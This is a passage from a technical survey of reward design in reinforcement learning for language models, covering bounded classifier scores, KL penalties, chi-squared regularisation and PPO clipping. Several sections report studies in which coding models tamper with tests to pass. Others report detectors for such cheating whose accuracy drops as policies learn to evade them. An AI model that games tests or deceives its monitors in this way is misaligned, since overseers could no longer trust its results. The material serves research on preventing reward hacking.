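where the slope of $f$ must stay below a fixed limit. The score can grow without end, but only at a limited rate. When Arjovsky and colleagues trained both kinds of network to tell two bell-shaped distributions apart, the ordinary discriminator saturated and the Wasserstein critic kept a usable slope everywhere. They enforced the limit by clamping every weight in the network to between −0.01 and 0.01, which they themselves call "a clearly terrible way" to do it, since a tight clamp can make gradients vanish again and a loose one slows the critic's training.

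Neither remedy applies directly to RL, because the policy gradient uses only the classifier's scores, not its slope. A GAN's generator receives the discriminator's slope at the image it has just made, so where the discriminator is flat, the generator gets no signal about how to improve, even if much better images exist elsewhere. In RL, suppose three responses have violation log-odds of 8 and a fourth has −2. The classifier's slope is close to zero at the first three, but their penalty is 0.9997 and the fourth's is 0.119, so training moves the policy toward the fourth. Training stalls only when every sample is a confident violation.

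Conversely, a critic can provide a useful gradient even when its scores are useless as rewards. *Discriminating Against Unrealistic Interpolations in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) gives an example of a theoretically optimal Wasserstein critic that assigns its highest scores to points outside the real data. A generator can still learn from this critic's gradient, but a policy rewarded with its scores would move toward the unrealistic points.

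### Sparrow and Llama 2

Two early chat systems show how developers combined a classifier with a preference score. Both are history by now, several generations behind current models.

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) describes how DeepMind trained Sparrow, a dialogue agent that searched the web for evidence, to follow 23 rules, such as not making threats and not offering financial advice. A single classifier estimated the probability that a dialogue broke a given rule. During RL, the rule reward was the average score over all the rules. Glaese and colleagues subtracted the running mean from both the rule reward and the preference score, divided each by its running standard deviation, and added the two.

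Averaging across rules further shrinks the differences between high-confidence scores. If one of 23 rules is certainly violated, the average falls by 0.043, and moving that rule's log-odds from 4 to 8 changes the average by less than 0.001. Normalisation then changes the scale as training proceeds, so a bounded probability can become a heavy penalty once violations are rare. In a simplified case with one rule and near-certain scores, a violation lowers the normalised score by 2 points when half of all responses break the rule and by about 10 when one in a hundred does.

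Sparrow also generated several candidate answers and picked the one with the highest value of

$$\sigma\big(R_{\text{pref}} - \bar R_{\text{pref}}\big)\,\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n} q_i\Big)^{1/n},$$

where $R_{\text{pref}}$ is the preference score, $\bar R_{\text{pref}}$ its average on a validation set and $q_i$ the probability that the answer follows rule $i$. The logarithm of the second factor is an average of $\log q_i$, so this formula does separate bad from worse. With 23 rules and one violation, the factor is 0.91 at log-odds of 2, 0.84 at 4 and 0.71 at 8. It still isn't a veto. An answer that almost certainly breaks one rule but has a preference factor of 0.9 gets 0.64, which beats a fully compliant answer of average quality at 0.5.

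When people tried to make Sparrow break a specified rule, they succeeded in 8% of conversations. Glaese and colleagues found that training on preferences alone increased violations, and that adding the rule scores reduced them. They did not compare probabilities with log-odds.

Meta's Llama 2 chat models (2023) were trained with a gate that chose between two reward models, one scoring safety and the other helpfulness, both from 0 to 1. The reward was the safety score if the prompt was tagged as potentially unsafe or the response's safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. Meta then applied the logit function, the inverse of the sigmoid, and rescaled the result before subtracting the KL penalty.

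The logit step removes the flat region among confident violations. Safety scores of 0.119, 0.018 and 0.0003 become −2, −4 and −8 again, and helpfulness can't offset them because the helpfulness score no longer enters the reward. The reward is still flat beyond the threshold, where safety scores of 0.16 and 0.99 both have no effect on an untagged prompt. The gate can also score a likely violation above a safe but useless answer. Before rescaling, an answer with a safety score of 0.14 gets −1.8, while a safe answer with a helpfulness score of 0.01 gets −4.6.

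### What rubric judges show about saturation

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the three forms of score directly in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*. They gave a language model a response and one criterion from a rubric, and computed the log-odds that it would answer "Yes" rather than "No". They then averaged these scores over all the criteria, as raw log-odds, probabilities or verdicts. A group of responses counted as correctly ranked only if every response that satisfied more criteria ranked above every response that satisfied fewer. The last column gives the quality of a model after RL with each score.

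| Score | PointRubric, Mistral-7B judge | PointRubric, Qwen3.6-27B judge | RubricHub-6, Mistral-7B judge | RubricHub-6, Qwen3.6-27B judge | WritingBench after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 75.3% | 84.9% | 14.9% | 37.0% | 45.8 |
| Probability | 74.6% | 85.1% | 13.5% | 36.1% | 48.5 |
| Verdict | 31.4% | 62.8% | 2.3% | 17.2% | – |
| Dual-Center Clipping | 77.2% | 85.4% | 16.1% | 42.1% | 52.2 |

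Verdicts ranked poorly because they produce many ties. Probabilities ranked about as well as log-odds, even though the sigmoid had pushed up to 94% of them above 0.98 or below 0.02 and removed most of the information about degree.

The last method in the table, Dual-Center Clipping (DCC), chooses its limits separately for each group of responses. It sorts all the log-odds in the group and splits them into a low and a high cluster, at the point where the scores lie closest to their own cluster's median. The two medians, $c_-$ and $c_+$, become the limits:

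$$h = \min\big(c_+, \max(c_-, s)\big).$$

Suppose response A gets log-odds of 20, −6 and −8 on three criteria, and response B gets 5, 3 and −5. B satisfies two criteria and A only one, but A has the higher sum, 6 against 3, because of its score of 20. The scores form two clusters, −8, −6, −5 and 3, 5, 20, with medians of −6 and 5. Clipping the scores to these medians lowers A's sum to −7 and leaves B's at 3. The sigmoid would also rank B first, but it does worse when most of a group's log-odds are negative, because it squeezes them together near zero, while DCC adjusts its limits to the scores.

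The variants that Fan and colleagues tried provide the clearest support for bounding. Clipping only the high scores at $c_+$ beat the raw log-odds in all four settings, so unlimited confidence on one criterion hurt the results. Adding the lower limit made almost no difference overall, with 1,007 of 1,964 groups correct against 1,004. Fixed limits at zero gave erratic results. With the Mistral judge on PointRubric, capping scores at zero cut accuracy from 75.3% to 32.4%.

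Fan and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B with GRPO for one epoch, using each kind of score as the reward and Qwen3.6-27B as the judge. The untrained model scored 43.3 on WritingBench, which has a scale of 10 to 100. The probability reward raised this score about twice as much as the log-odds reward did, and DCC raised it more than three times as much. Each reward's result is an average of three training runs, which differed by less than a point.

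These results favour saturation, but the test suits it because the correct ranking depends only on how many criteria a response satisfies, so a score loses nothing by treating gross and narrow failures alike. The study therefore can't show whether clipping would make a dangerous violation look no worse than a mild one. DCC's limits also shift with the group, and the running clip that failed in Fu and colleagues' PPO experiments had shifting limits too. Once every response satisfies every criterion, both medians lie among the positive scores, and the policy can still gain by making the judge more certain. One epoch may be too short for this to cause trouble.

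### How heavy a detector's penalty must be

Coding models can pass a test by solving the problem or by tampering with the test, and several groups have used the output of detectors for such cheating as a penalty. Current detectors are good, but their performance varies. In *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark built from eleven public datasets, off-the-shelf language models scored a random hack above a random honest attempt 82% to 96% of the time. The four strongest models did worse on data from agents that use tools over many turns.

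Suppose passing the tests earns 1 point and the penalty is $\lambda$ times the detector's score. Let $q$ be the average score of a hack and $f$ the average score of an honest attempt that fails. A hack then earns $1-\lambda q$ and an honest failure earns $-\lambda f$, so hacking is worse than failing only if

$$\lambda > \frac{1}{q-f}.$$

The same formula covers yes/no verdicts, with $q$ as the detection rate and $f$ as the false-alarm rate. It matters most on problems the policy can't solve, where the alternative to hacking is failing.

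Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested several penalty weights in *HACKTRACE*. Their detector reads the internal activations of the policy, Qwen3-8B, while it writes code. They compared it with a self-report probe, which reads the activations after the model is asked whether it answered truthfully. Some training problems had faulty tests that no honest solution could pass. The table gives the share of passing solutions that cheated during the first 120 training steps, measured on separate problems with correct tests.

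| Weight $\lambda$ | HACKTRACE | Self-report probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 82% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 53% |
| 1 | 30% | 39% |
| 10 | 3% | 4% |

At a weight of 0.5, HACKTRACE gave cheating passes an average score of 0.88 and failures 0.16, so the formula requires a weight above 1.4. Although the detector caught nearly every cheat, a cheat still earned 0.56 points, compared with −0.08 for a failure. The formula does not explain why HACKTRACE suppressed cheats less than the probe did at this weight despite scoring them higher, and Jiang and colleagues do not explain it either. Nor does the formula explain why cheating under HACKTRACE disappeared with longer training at a weight of 1, where a cheat still earned slightly more than a failure.

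A heavy weight also multiplies small scores on honest work. In runs with correct tests and a weight of 10, the self-report probe's penalty on honest passing solutions averaged 1.99 points late in the first 120 steps, twice the reward for passing. The share of attempts in which the policy submitted no code rose from 41% at step 120 to 90% at step 360.

Jiang and colleagues tried a hinge, $\lambda\max(0, p-0.5)$, which ignores scores below 0.5. Between steps 260 and 360, honest passes made up 17% of attempts, compared with 6% under the plain probability. Cheating also rose, from 0.6% to 5.2% of passes. One would expect this if the policy used the unpenalized range below the threshold, but with only six runs, the plausible range for the hinge's cheating rate is 0.2% to 14%. Retraining the probe on more complete labels worked better than reshaping its penalty, giving 26% honest passes and 0.5%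 cheating with no hinge.

### Penalising a flagged response or filtering it out

A developer can also discard flagged responses so they don't affect the update. *Steering RL Training*, a benchmark of interventions against reward hacking, compares discarding with penalizing by training Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole in the tests. The penalty equalled the reward for a correct solution, and each setting had three training runs. Without any intervention, the trained model hacked 79% of the time.

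With a perfect monitor, hacking fell to about 0% with penalties and 0.9% with filtering. Filtering removes successful hacks but doesn't train the policy to avoid them, and unflagged behaviour that resembled hacking kept growing. The gap between penalties and filtering widened with weaker monitors. Across all monitors, hacking passed 20% in four filtered runs and one penalised run. An AI judge with about 50% accuracy still gave some protection when used as a penalty, because it flagged 85 to 95% of the hacks, but the policy learned to hack in two of the three runs that used the judge as a filter.

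At equal monitor accuracy, models trained with filtering solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than models trained with a penalty. This is probably because a false alarm only wastes a sample under filtering, while under a penalty it trains the policy to avoid good code.

The penalised run that failed used a monitor with 90% accuracy, which catches 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts. The formula requires a penalty of at least 1.25 times the reward for such a monitor, but the benchmark set the penalty equal to the reward, so the average hack earned more than the average failure. The runs with 70% accuracy needed a penalty of at least 2.5 times the reward, yet the policies in those runs didn't learn to hack. This suggests that chance discoveries early in training matter as much as the average reward. A probe with about 80% accuracy prevented hacking in all three runs,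 so the kind of mistakes a monitor makes also matters.

A detector's accuracy can fall once a policy trains against it. In the benchmark, accuracy dropped by about 16 points over the runs that ended in hacking. Jiang and colleagues saw a larger fall with a detector based on word frequencies. At first it scored a cheating solution higher than an honest one 96% of the time, but by step 240 it did so only 14% of the time, so it usually penalised the honest solution more. Cheating returned to 46% of passing solutions in training. A bounded score limits how much the policy can gain by deceiving the detector on one response, but with a weight of 10 that limit is still ten times the reward for passing.

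Filtering can also happen before RL begins. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on about 15,600 arithmetic puzzle solutions written by a stronger model. In 1.2% of these, the stronger model had tampered with the test or the puzzle. After RL, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked in 96% of its answers. The researchers then subtracted a flat 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the reward of 1 for each hack. Every penalty brought hacking below 20%, and larger penalties reduced it more. The share of puzzles the model really solved kept rising.

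These penalties worked even though a caught hack always earned more than an honest failure. The policy could solve many of the puzzles, and a real solution earned the full point. On puzzles it couldn't solve, the size of the penalty may not have mattered, because GRPO gives a single caught hack in a group of failures the same advantage whether it earns 0.75 points or 0.25.

Removing the hacks from the fine-tuning data worked best. Hacking stayed near zero throughout RL, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than under any penalty. Both the filter and the penalties used exact checks here, since a program can check the arithmetic and detect any change to the files. With a learned critic, the filter would miss some hacks, and in the same experiments, fine-tuning data with 1.2% hacks was enough to start the behaviour.

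## KL penalties, KL caps and clipped policy updates

Developers often penalise a policy for moving away from a reference model, to keep it near the outputs on which a learned critic is reliable. According to Lambert, most reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) systems still used a KL penalty for this in 2026. The penalty for one response has no upper limit, but it grows only with the logarithm of how much more likely the response is under the policy than under the reference model. An extreme reward for a rare response can therefore easily outweigh the penalty.

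### The penalty for one response and four ways to limit drift

The KL divergence in the RLHF objective is an average over the policy's own responses, so training can apply it one response at a time. Each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ earns

$$R(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Divergence computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. If the policy has made a response 1,000 times more likely, the penalty is 6.9 nats, or 0.69 points at a weight $\beta$ of 0.1. If it has made the response a million times more likely, the penalty is 13.8 nats, or 1.38 points. A response that has become less likely receives a bonus, although the average penalty over all responses is never negative.

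Developers limit the divergence in four main ways.

| Method | Rule | What the policy can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight | Subtract $\beta$ for every nat | Drift any distance, as long as each further nat adds more than $\beta$ to the mean reward |
| Adaptive weight | Raise $\beta$ when the divergence exceeds a target and lower it when the divergence falls short | Choose any outputs that keep the divergence near the target |
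| Hard budget | Allow at most $d$ nats | Spend the $d$ nats on any outputs, with no penalty below the limit |
| Early stopping | End training at a chosen divergence | Raise the score by the fastest route until then |

With a fixed weight, rescaling the reward changes how strong the penalty is relative to the reward, as happened with min-max scaling. An adaptive weight compensates for this. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) recounts that Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI used one in 2019 to hold the divergence near a target. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) gives a simple rule for adapting the weight. After each update, the rule halves $\beta$ if the divergence is below two thirds of the target and doubles it if the divergence is above one and a half times the target. This rule measures divergence from the policy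 before the update, whereas RLHF measures it from a frozen reference model.

A hard cap on KL leads to the same form of optimal policy as a fixed penalty weight $\beta$. The two solutions are identical when $\beta$ equals the extra reward that raising the cap by one nat would bring. All four methods control how far the policy moves, but the critic's scores determine which outputs it moves toward.

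In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained policies against small reward models and used a larger one as the standard of true quality. As the policy's KL divergence from its starting point grew, true quality rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. A KL penalty made the policy settle earlier, much as early stopping would, but did not improve true quality at a given divergence. This fits the results of Fu and colleagues, who found that a heavier KL weight reduced reward hacking, but that policies trained with a sigmoid applied to the reward won more often at similar raw scores.

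### Catastrophic Goodhart

Kwa and colleagues write the reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value of a response and $X$ is the critic's error. They ask whether a KL penalty can keep $V$ high while the policy maximises $U$. This depends on how often the reference model's responses receive extreme rewards. Let $\bar F(t)$ be the probability that a response from the reference model scores above $t$. The rewards have a heavy tail if $\bar F(t)$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-at}$ with $a > 0$. For example, the tail is heavy for a power law such as $\bar F(t) = t^{-3}$ and light for a normal distribution.

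Their theorem covers any heavy-tailed reward with a finite mean. For any target $M$, however high, and any divergence $\varepsilon$ above zero, however small, some policy has a mean reward above $M$ and a divergence below $\varepsilon$. The proof constructs this policy by raising the probability of scoring above $t$ to $c/t$, without changing the relative probabilities on either side of $t$. Those responses each earn more than $t$, so for large $t$ the mean reward rises by about $c$ or more. The divergence is at most about

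$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{\bar F(t)}.$$

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of $t$, so the divergence approaches zero as $t$ increases. For $\bar F(t)=t^{-3}$ and $c=1$, the expression is 0.021 nats at $t=1{,}000$ and 0.00004 at $t=1{,}000{,}000$. For the light tail $\bar F(t)=e^{-t}$, it equals $c$ for every $t$, so the policy can't get the extra reward while keeping the divergence near zero.

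If the critic's error has a heavy tail and true value has a light one, nearly all of this gain is error. The reward can grow without limit while true value ends up no higher than the reference model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Suppose the reference model gives a worthless response once in a billion times, the critic scores it at 10,000, and everything else scores 0. Raising its probability to one in a thousand costs

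$$0.001\log\frac{10^{-3}}{10^{-9}} + 0.999\log\frac{0.999}{1-10^{-9}} \approx 0.013 \text{ nats}$$

and adds 10 points to the mean reward. The penalty would outweigh the gain only at a weight of about 780 or more, which would also suppress almost all ordinary learning.

If a cap limits the reward to 5, the same change adds at most 0.005 points, and any weight above 0.39 makes the penalty larger than that gain. At $\beta=0.5$, the best policy gives the response about once in 45,000 times, but at $\beta=0.1$ it gives the response almost every time. This is because going from one in a billion to certainty adds a divergence of 20.7 nats, which is a penalty of only 2.07 points against a reward of 5. In practice, many ordinary responses might also reach the cap at a much lower divergence, and the policy would then prefer those.

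The cap has to apply to the reward for each response rather than to the mean. Kwa and colleagues consider a bounded function of the mean reward and find that it makes the problem worse, because once the mean is high enough, the policy gains most by reducing its KL divergence. In the example, 999 responses in 1,000 score zero, yet the sigmoid of the mean reward is 0.99995, close to its maximum. The mean of the individual sigmoids is only 0.5005, barely above the 0.5 that the policy would get without the hack.

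A bound can also remove information that matters. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose true profits have heavy tails. Clipped rewards would penalize all losses beyond the bound equally, so the agent would have no incentive to limit how far its biggest losses exceeded it.

### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

The theorem proves that such policies exist but not that training finds them. A response with a probability of one in a billion will rarely appear in the training samples. Kwa and colleagues also note that the outcome depends on how training proceeds.

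"Catastrophic Goodhart" looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. It used both models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores looked approximately normal. So did Starling's scores on the Llama texts, but its scores on random tokens were ambiguous. Because 16,000 samples provide little information about one-in-a-billion events, the paper also searched for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that using it in 1% of responses would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the mean score by less than 0.03 points.

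These results suggest that the two reward models have light tails, but the search covered only a tiny part of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences. Both models are from 2023, and a later critic, or a reward such as trading profit, could have a heavier tail.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the critic's errors have a light tail and are independent of true value, lowering $\beta$ raises true value without limit, provided that true value has no upper limit. But Gao and colleagues still saw quality fall, and Kwa and colleagues suggest that this happened because error and value were dependent. In their example, the critic is accurate on very good and very bad responses but makes large errors, in both directions, on average ones. The errors have a light tail and average zero at every level of quality. Even so, the highest scores go mostly to average responses with large positive errors,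 so selecting ever more strongly for score brings true value back to average.

Kwa and colleagues also argue that a KL cap could encourage a few severe hacks. In their toy model, a policy can adjust the quality of its normal responses, how often it hacks and how extreme each hack is. Under a cap, it can make its hacks more extreme only by hacking less often or lowering quality. Once hacks supply most of the reward, lowering quality loses much less reward than hacking less often. They therefore think it likely that true value would fall to about the reference model's level, although they don't prove this.

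### Penalties that rise faster for rare outputs

A chi-squared penalty replaces the logarithm of the probability ratio with the ratio itself. In the form that Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use, the divergence is

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] - 1.$$

In the example above, raising the response from one in a billion to one in a thousand multiplies its probability by a million. The KL divergence is 0.013 and the chi-squared divergence is about 1,000. At a weight of 0.1, the chi-squared penalty is 100 points, ten times the gain in mean reward. A smaller increase is still worth its penalty, so the best policy gives the response, but only about once in 20,000 times.

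Chi-squared also has a direct connection to the critic's error. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) includes an inequality that, applied to the error $X$, becomes

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[X]\big| \le \sqrt{1+\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[X^2]}.$$

The last factor is the critic's typical error on the reference model's outputs, which a developer can estimate by checking samples. In the example it is 0.32, and the first factor is about 32, so the average error under the new policy can be at most 10, which is exactly how much the hack added. By the heavy-tail theorem, the KL divergence alone cannot give a comparable guarantee. But the developer's samples would almost certainly miss the one-in-a-billion response, so the estimate of typical error would be too low.

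Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) combine the two penalties in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. For a reward between 0 and $R$, this reduces the largest factor by which the best policy can multiply an output's probability from about $e^{R/\beta}$ to about $1+R/\beta$, up to a constant factor. For $R=5$ and $\beta=0.5$, the limit falls from about 22,000 to about 11.

They applied the mixed penalty to Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO's loss contains the logarithm of the probability ratio, and their version, χPO, adds the ratio itself to that logarithm. They trained a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline. The table gives win rates averaged over three runs.

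| Weight $\beta$ | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

Comparing the methods at the same $\beta$ favours χPO, because its penalty is stronger at any given weight. At their best settings, the two differ by less than the variation between runs. χPO's advantage is that it tolerates long training and a badly chosen weight, much as the sigmoid did for Fu and colleagues. Developers still have to choose a weight, and the best one depends on quantities they can't observe. The theory also assumes that a single score explains all preferences. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can give an equally strong guarantee if preferences can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A.

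Laidlaw and colleagues tested a chi-squared penalty with RL. In their RLHF experiment, a small reward model supplied the training score and a larger one measured true reward. Without a penalty, true reward fell from 16.37 to 9.16. With the best weight for each penalty, it reached 16.81 with KL and 16.94 with chi-squared. This difference is smaller than the standard deviation of the KL runs (0.27), though the chi-squared runs varied less (0.07).

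In the other environments, what the divergence measured mattered more than whether it was chi-squared or KL. One task was to give insulin to simulated diabetes patients, with a training reward that put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy could stay close to the reference policy's choices by giving slightly less insulin at each step, while blood glucose gradually drifted far outside the healthy range. Penalising the divergence between action choices let these small deviations add up, and with either divergence the true reward was about −74,000, no better than the reference policy's. Penalising the divergence between the situations each policy reached and the actions it took in them gave −47,600 with chi-squared and −48,900 with KL.

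This second kind of penalty is harder to apply because nobody can compute the distribution of situations exactly. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a discriminator to estimate it, so the penalty came from another learned critic. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single response, but they can differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, object that the chi-squared method of Laidlaw and colleagues relies on one training reward and gives only a weak worst-case guarantee. Their alternative considers every true reward with a given correlation to the training reward and trains the policy for the worst of them. It did better on worst-case reward in five environments. However, the developer has to choose the correlation, which places no constraint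 on situations that the reference policy never visits.

A chi-squared penalty can also interfere with exploration, in which training rewards a policy for trying unfamiliar outputs. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) proves that under this penalty, one form of exploration bonus instead pulls the policy back to the reference model. But in simulations for *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026), which included exploration, mixing chi-squared with KL left a smaller gap to the best policy than KL alone.

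### Estimating the divergence, and clamping the estimate

A trainer can't compute the exact KL divergence of a language model, because that would require summing over every possible response. It estimates the divergence from the tokens that the policy samples. Let $r = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi$ be the ratio of the two models' probabilities for a sampled token. Three estimators are common:

$$K_1 = -\log r, \qquad K_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log r)^2, \qquad K_3 = r - 1 - \log r.$$

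| Token's probability under the policy | $K_1$ | $K_2$ | $K_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times the reference | 6.9 | 23.9 | 5.9 |
| Equal to the reference | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/1,000 of the reference | −6.9 | 23.9 | 992 |

$K_1$ and $K_3$ both average to the true divergence, but they can have very different effects on training. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares them both when the estimate is subtracted from the reward without being differentiated and when it is added to the loss and differentiated.

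Only $K_1$ in the reward gives the correct gradient on average. $K_1$ in the loss has an average gradient of zero, so it adds noise without restraining the policy, and it made several runs unstable. $K_3$ in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every weight tested. $K_3$ in the loss, which GRPO popularized, trained stably, but at each token it follows the gradient of a different divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$.

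This last form contains a hidden saturation. Differentiating $K_3$ for a sampled token gives

$$\nabla_\theta K_3 = (1-r)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi.$$

The factor $1-r$ is 0.9 when the policy has made a token ten times more likely than the reference does, and 0.999999 when it has made the token a million times more likely. The corresponding factors for $K_1$ in the reward are 2.3 and 13.8. The value of $K_3$ keeps growing as the policy overuses a token, but the factor $1-r$ can't exceed 1. In the earlier example, the divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ is about 0.001 nats when the policy raises an output's probability to one in a thousand, whether the reference probability was one in a billion or far lower. The usual GRPO penalty should therefore give little protection against rare outputs with extreme rewards.

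Shah and colleagues did not test that case, since their rewards came from exact checks of mathematical answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and both models did better with $K_1$ in the reward than with $K_3$ in the loss. At a weight of 0.05, Qwen's relative improvement averaged 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside its training. Llama's averaged 16% on mathematics and 4% on science. For diffusion language models, *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports that $K_1$ and $K_3$ were unstable, while $K_2$ gave steady gradients.

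Some training code also clamps the KL estimate for each token, for example to between −10 and 10, so that a single extreme token can't dominate an update. The effect depends on where the estimate is used. If it is part of the reward, a token clamped at 10 still receives the maximum penalty of $10\beta$, which discourages the policy from choosing it. Moving further from the reference on that token doesn't increase the penalty, so the clamp acts as a per-event cap.

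When the clamped KL penalty is part of the loss, its gradient is zero wherever the penalty exceeds the limit. With $K_3$ and a limit of 10, this happens once the policy has made a sampled token about 60,000 times more likely than the reference does, or about 14 times less likely. The clamp therefore removes the direct gradient on the tokens that have drifted furthest. The penalty can then affect those tokens only indirectly, through its gradient on other tokens that share the same parameters.

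### Concentrating drift in a few tokens

The KL divergence for a whole response is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, so a cap on the total doesn't restrict how the policy distributes its drift across tokens. Suppose the cap is 10 nats for a response of 1,000 tokens. The policy could diverge by 0.01 nats at every token, which is enough to shift an even choice between two words to 57% against 43%. It could also leave 999 tokens unchanged and diverge by all 10 nats at one, which is enough to raise a word's probability from 1 in 22,000 to certainty. If that word determines whether the model refuses a harmful request, the second option changes behaviour far more.

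The KL objective doesn't prevent a policy from shifting sharply on a few tokens, and reward maximisation favours such a shift whenever those tokens determine the score. Averaging the divergence over tokens makes the problem worse, because a longer response dilutes the penalty for changing the decisive word. A limit on each token's divergence would rule out the sharp shift but would still allow small shifts everywhere, like the gradual changes in insulin doses.

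Concentrated drift can also be useful, since a model may learn to solve a problem by changing one early decision. Shah and colleagues cite a proposal by Vassoyan and colleagues to encourage exploration by dropping the KL penalty on the critical tokens where such decisions are made. A better decision and an exploit can't be told apart by their divergence alone.

### What PPO's clip limits

PPO's clipping uses a different comparison. It measures the ratio $\rho = \pi/\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ between the current policy and its own version from the start of the batch. For each token with advantage $A$, Schulman and colleagues maximise

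$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big).$$

With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the gradient behaves as follows.

| Advantage | $\rho$ below 0.8 | $\rho$ from 0.8 to 1.2 | $\rho$ above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Raises the probability | Raises the probability | Zero |
| Negative | Zero | Lowers the probability | Lowers the probability |

Suppose a token has an advantage of +1. The objective is 1.2 at both $\rho=1.2$ and $\rho=1.5$, so raising the token's probability beyond $\rho=1.2$ does not increase the objective. At $\rho=0.5$, the update has moved the probability in the wrong direction. The objective is 0.5, and the full gradient pushes the probability back up. For an advantage of −1, the objective is flat at −0.8 once $\rho$ falls below 0.8. If the probability has instead risen so that $\rho=1.5$, the objective is −1.5 and the gradient still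 lowers the probability.

Clipping removes the incentive to move the ratio past the limit, but the ratio can still pass it. When the advantage is positive, no gradient pulls the ratio back from 1.5 to 1.2. The first step on a batch starts at $\rho=1$, where the clip is inactive, so a large step can overshoot. Updates for other tokens can also push a clipped token's ratio further, because all tokens share the same parameters. The limit also resets with every batch, because the ratio is measured against the policy at the start of that batch. A rare token whose probability grows by a factor of 1.2 per batch becomes about a million times more likely after 76 batches.

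Schulman and colleagues compared clipping with penalties on the KL divergence from the previous policy, using seven simulated robotics tasks. Scores were scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1. Clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82, the best adaptive penalty weight 0.74 and the best fixed weight 0.72. Training with neither a clip nor a penalty scored −0.39. These results concern the stability of updates, since the tasks had no learned reward model for a policy to exploit.

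Later methods changed how clipping works. An upper limit of 1.2 on the probability ratio lets a token with a probability of 1% rise only to 1.2% before its gradient disappears, which can slow the discovery of unusual but useful steps. DAPO therefore raises the upper limit to 1.28 and keeps the lower one at 0.8. GSPO, from Alibaba's Qwen team, clips a length-adjusted ratio for the whole response, so it keeps or drops all the response's tokens together. CISPO, from MiniMax, caps the weight of a token's update but keeps its gradient, so tokens beyond the limit still contribute to learning. All three still measure change from a recent policy, so they don't limit the total distance from the reference model.

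### Training without a KL penalty

Many runs that train reasoning models on mathematics and code now omit the KL penalty. Shah and colleagues cite DAPO's argument that removing it lets the policy explore more and saves the memory a reference model would occupy. They also note that Prime-RL, an open-source training library, appears to have removed its KL loss term. In their own tests on predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, training without the penalty did best.

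The penalty helped in one of the settings tested. Large training systems often generate responses with a slightly outdated copy of the policy so generation and updating can run in parallel. When the copy lagged by 5 to 20 updates, some runs without a KL penalty became unstable, while $K_1$ in the reward and $K_3$ in the loss kept training stable. Regularly replacing the reference model with the current policy can let penalized runs perform as well as runs without a penalty. But each replacement resets the measured divergence to zero, so the total drift from the original model again has no limit.

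Omitting the KL penalty is safer with an exact answer checker, because the checker stays accurate as the policy moves away from the reference model. A policy can still exploit a faulty test, as the coding models in earlier experiments did. With a learned critic, omitting the penalty removes the only one of these restraints that discourages the policy from moving away from outputs the critic scores reliably.

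## Step-by-step scores that add up

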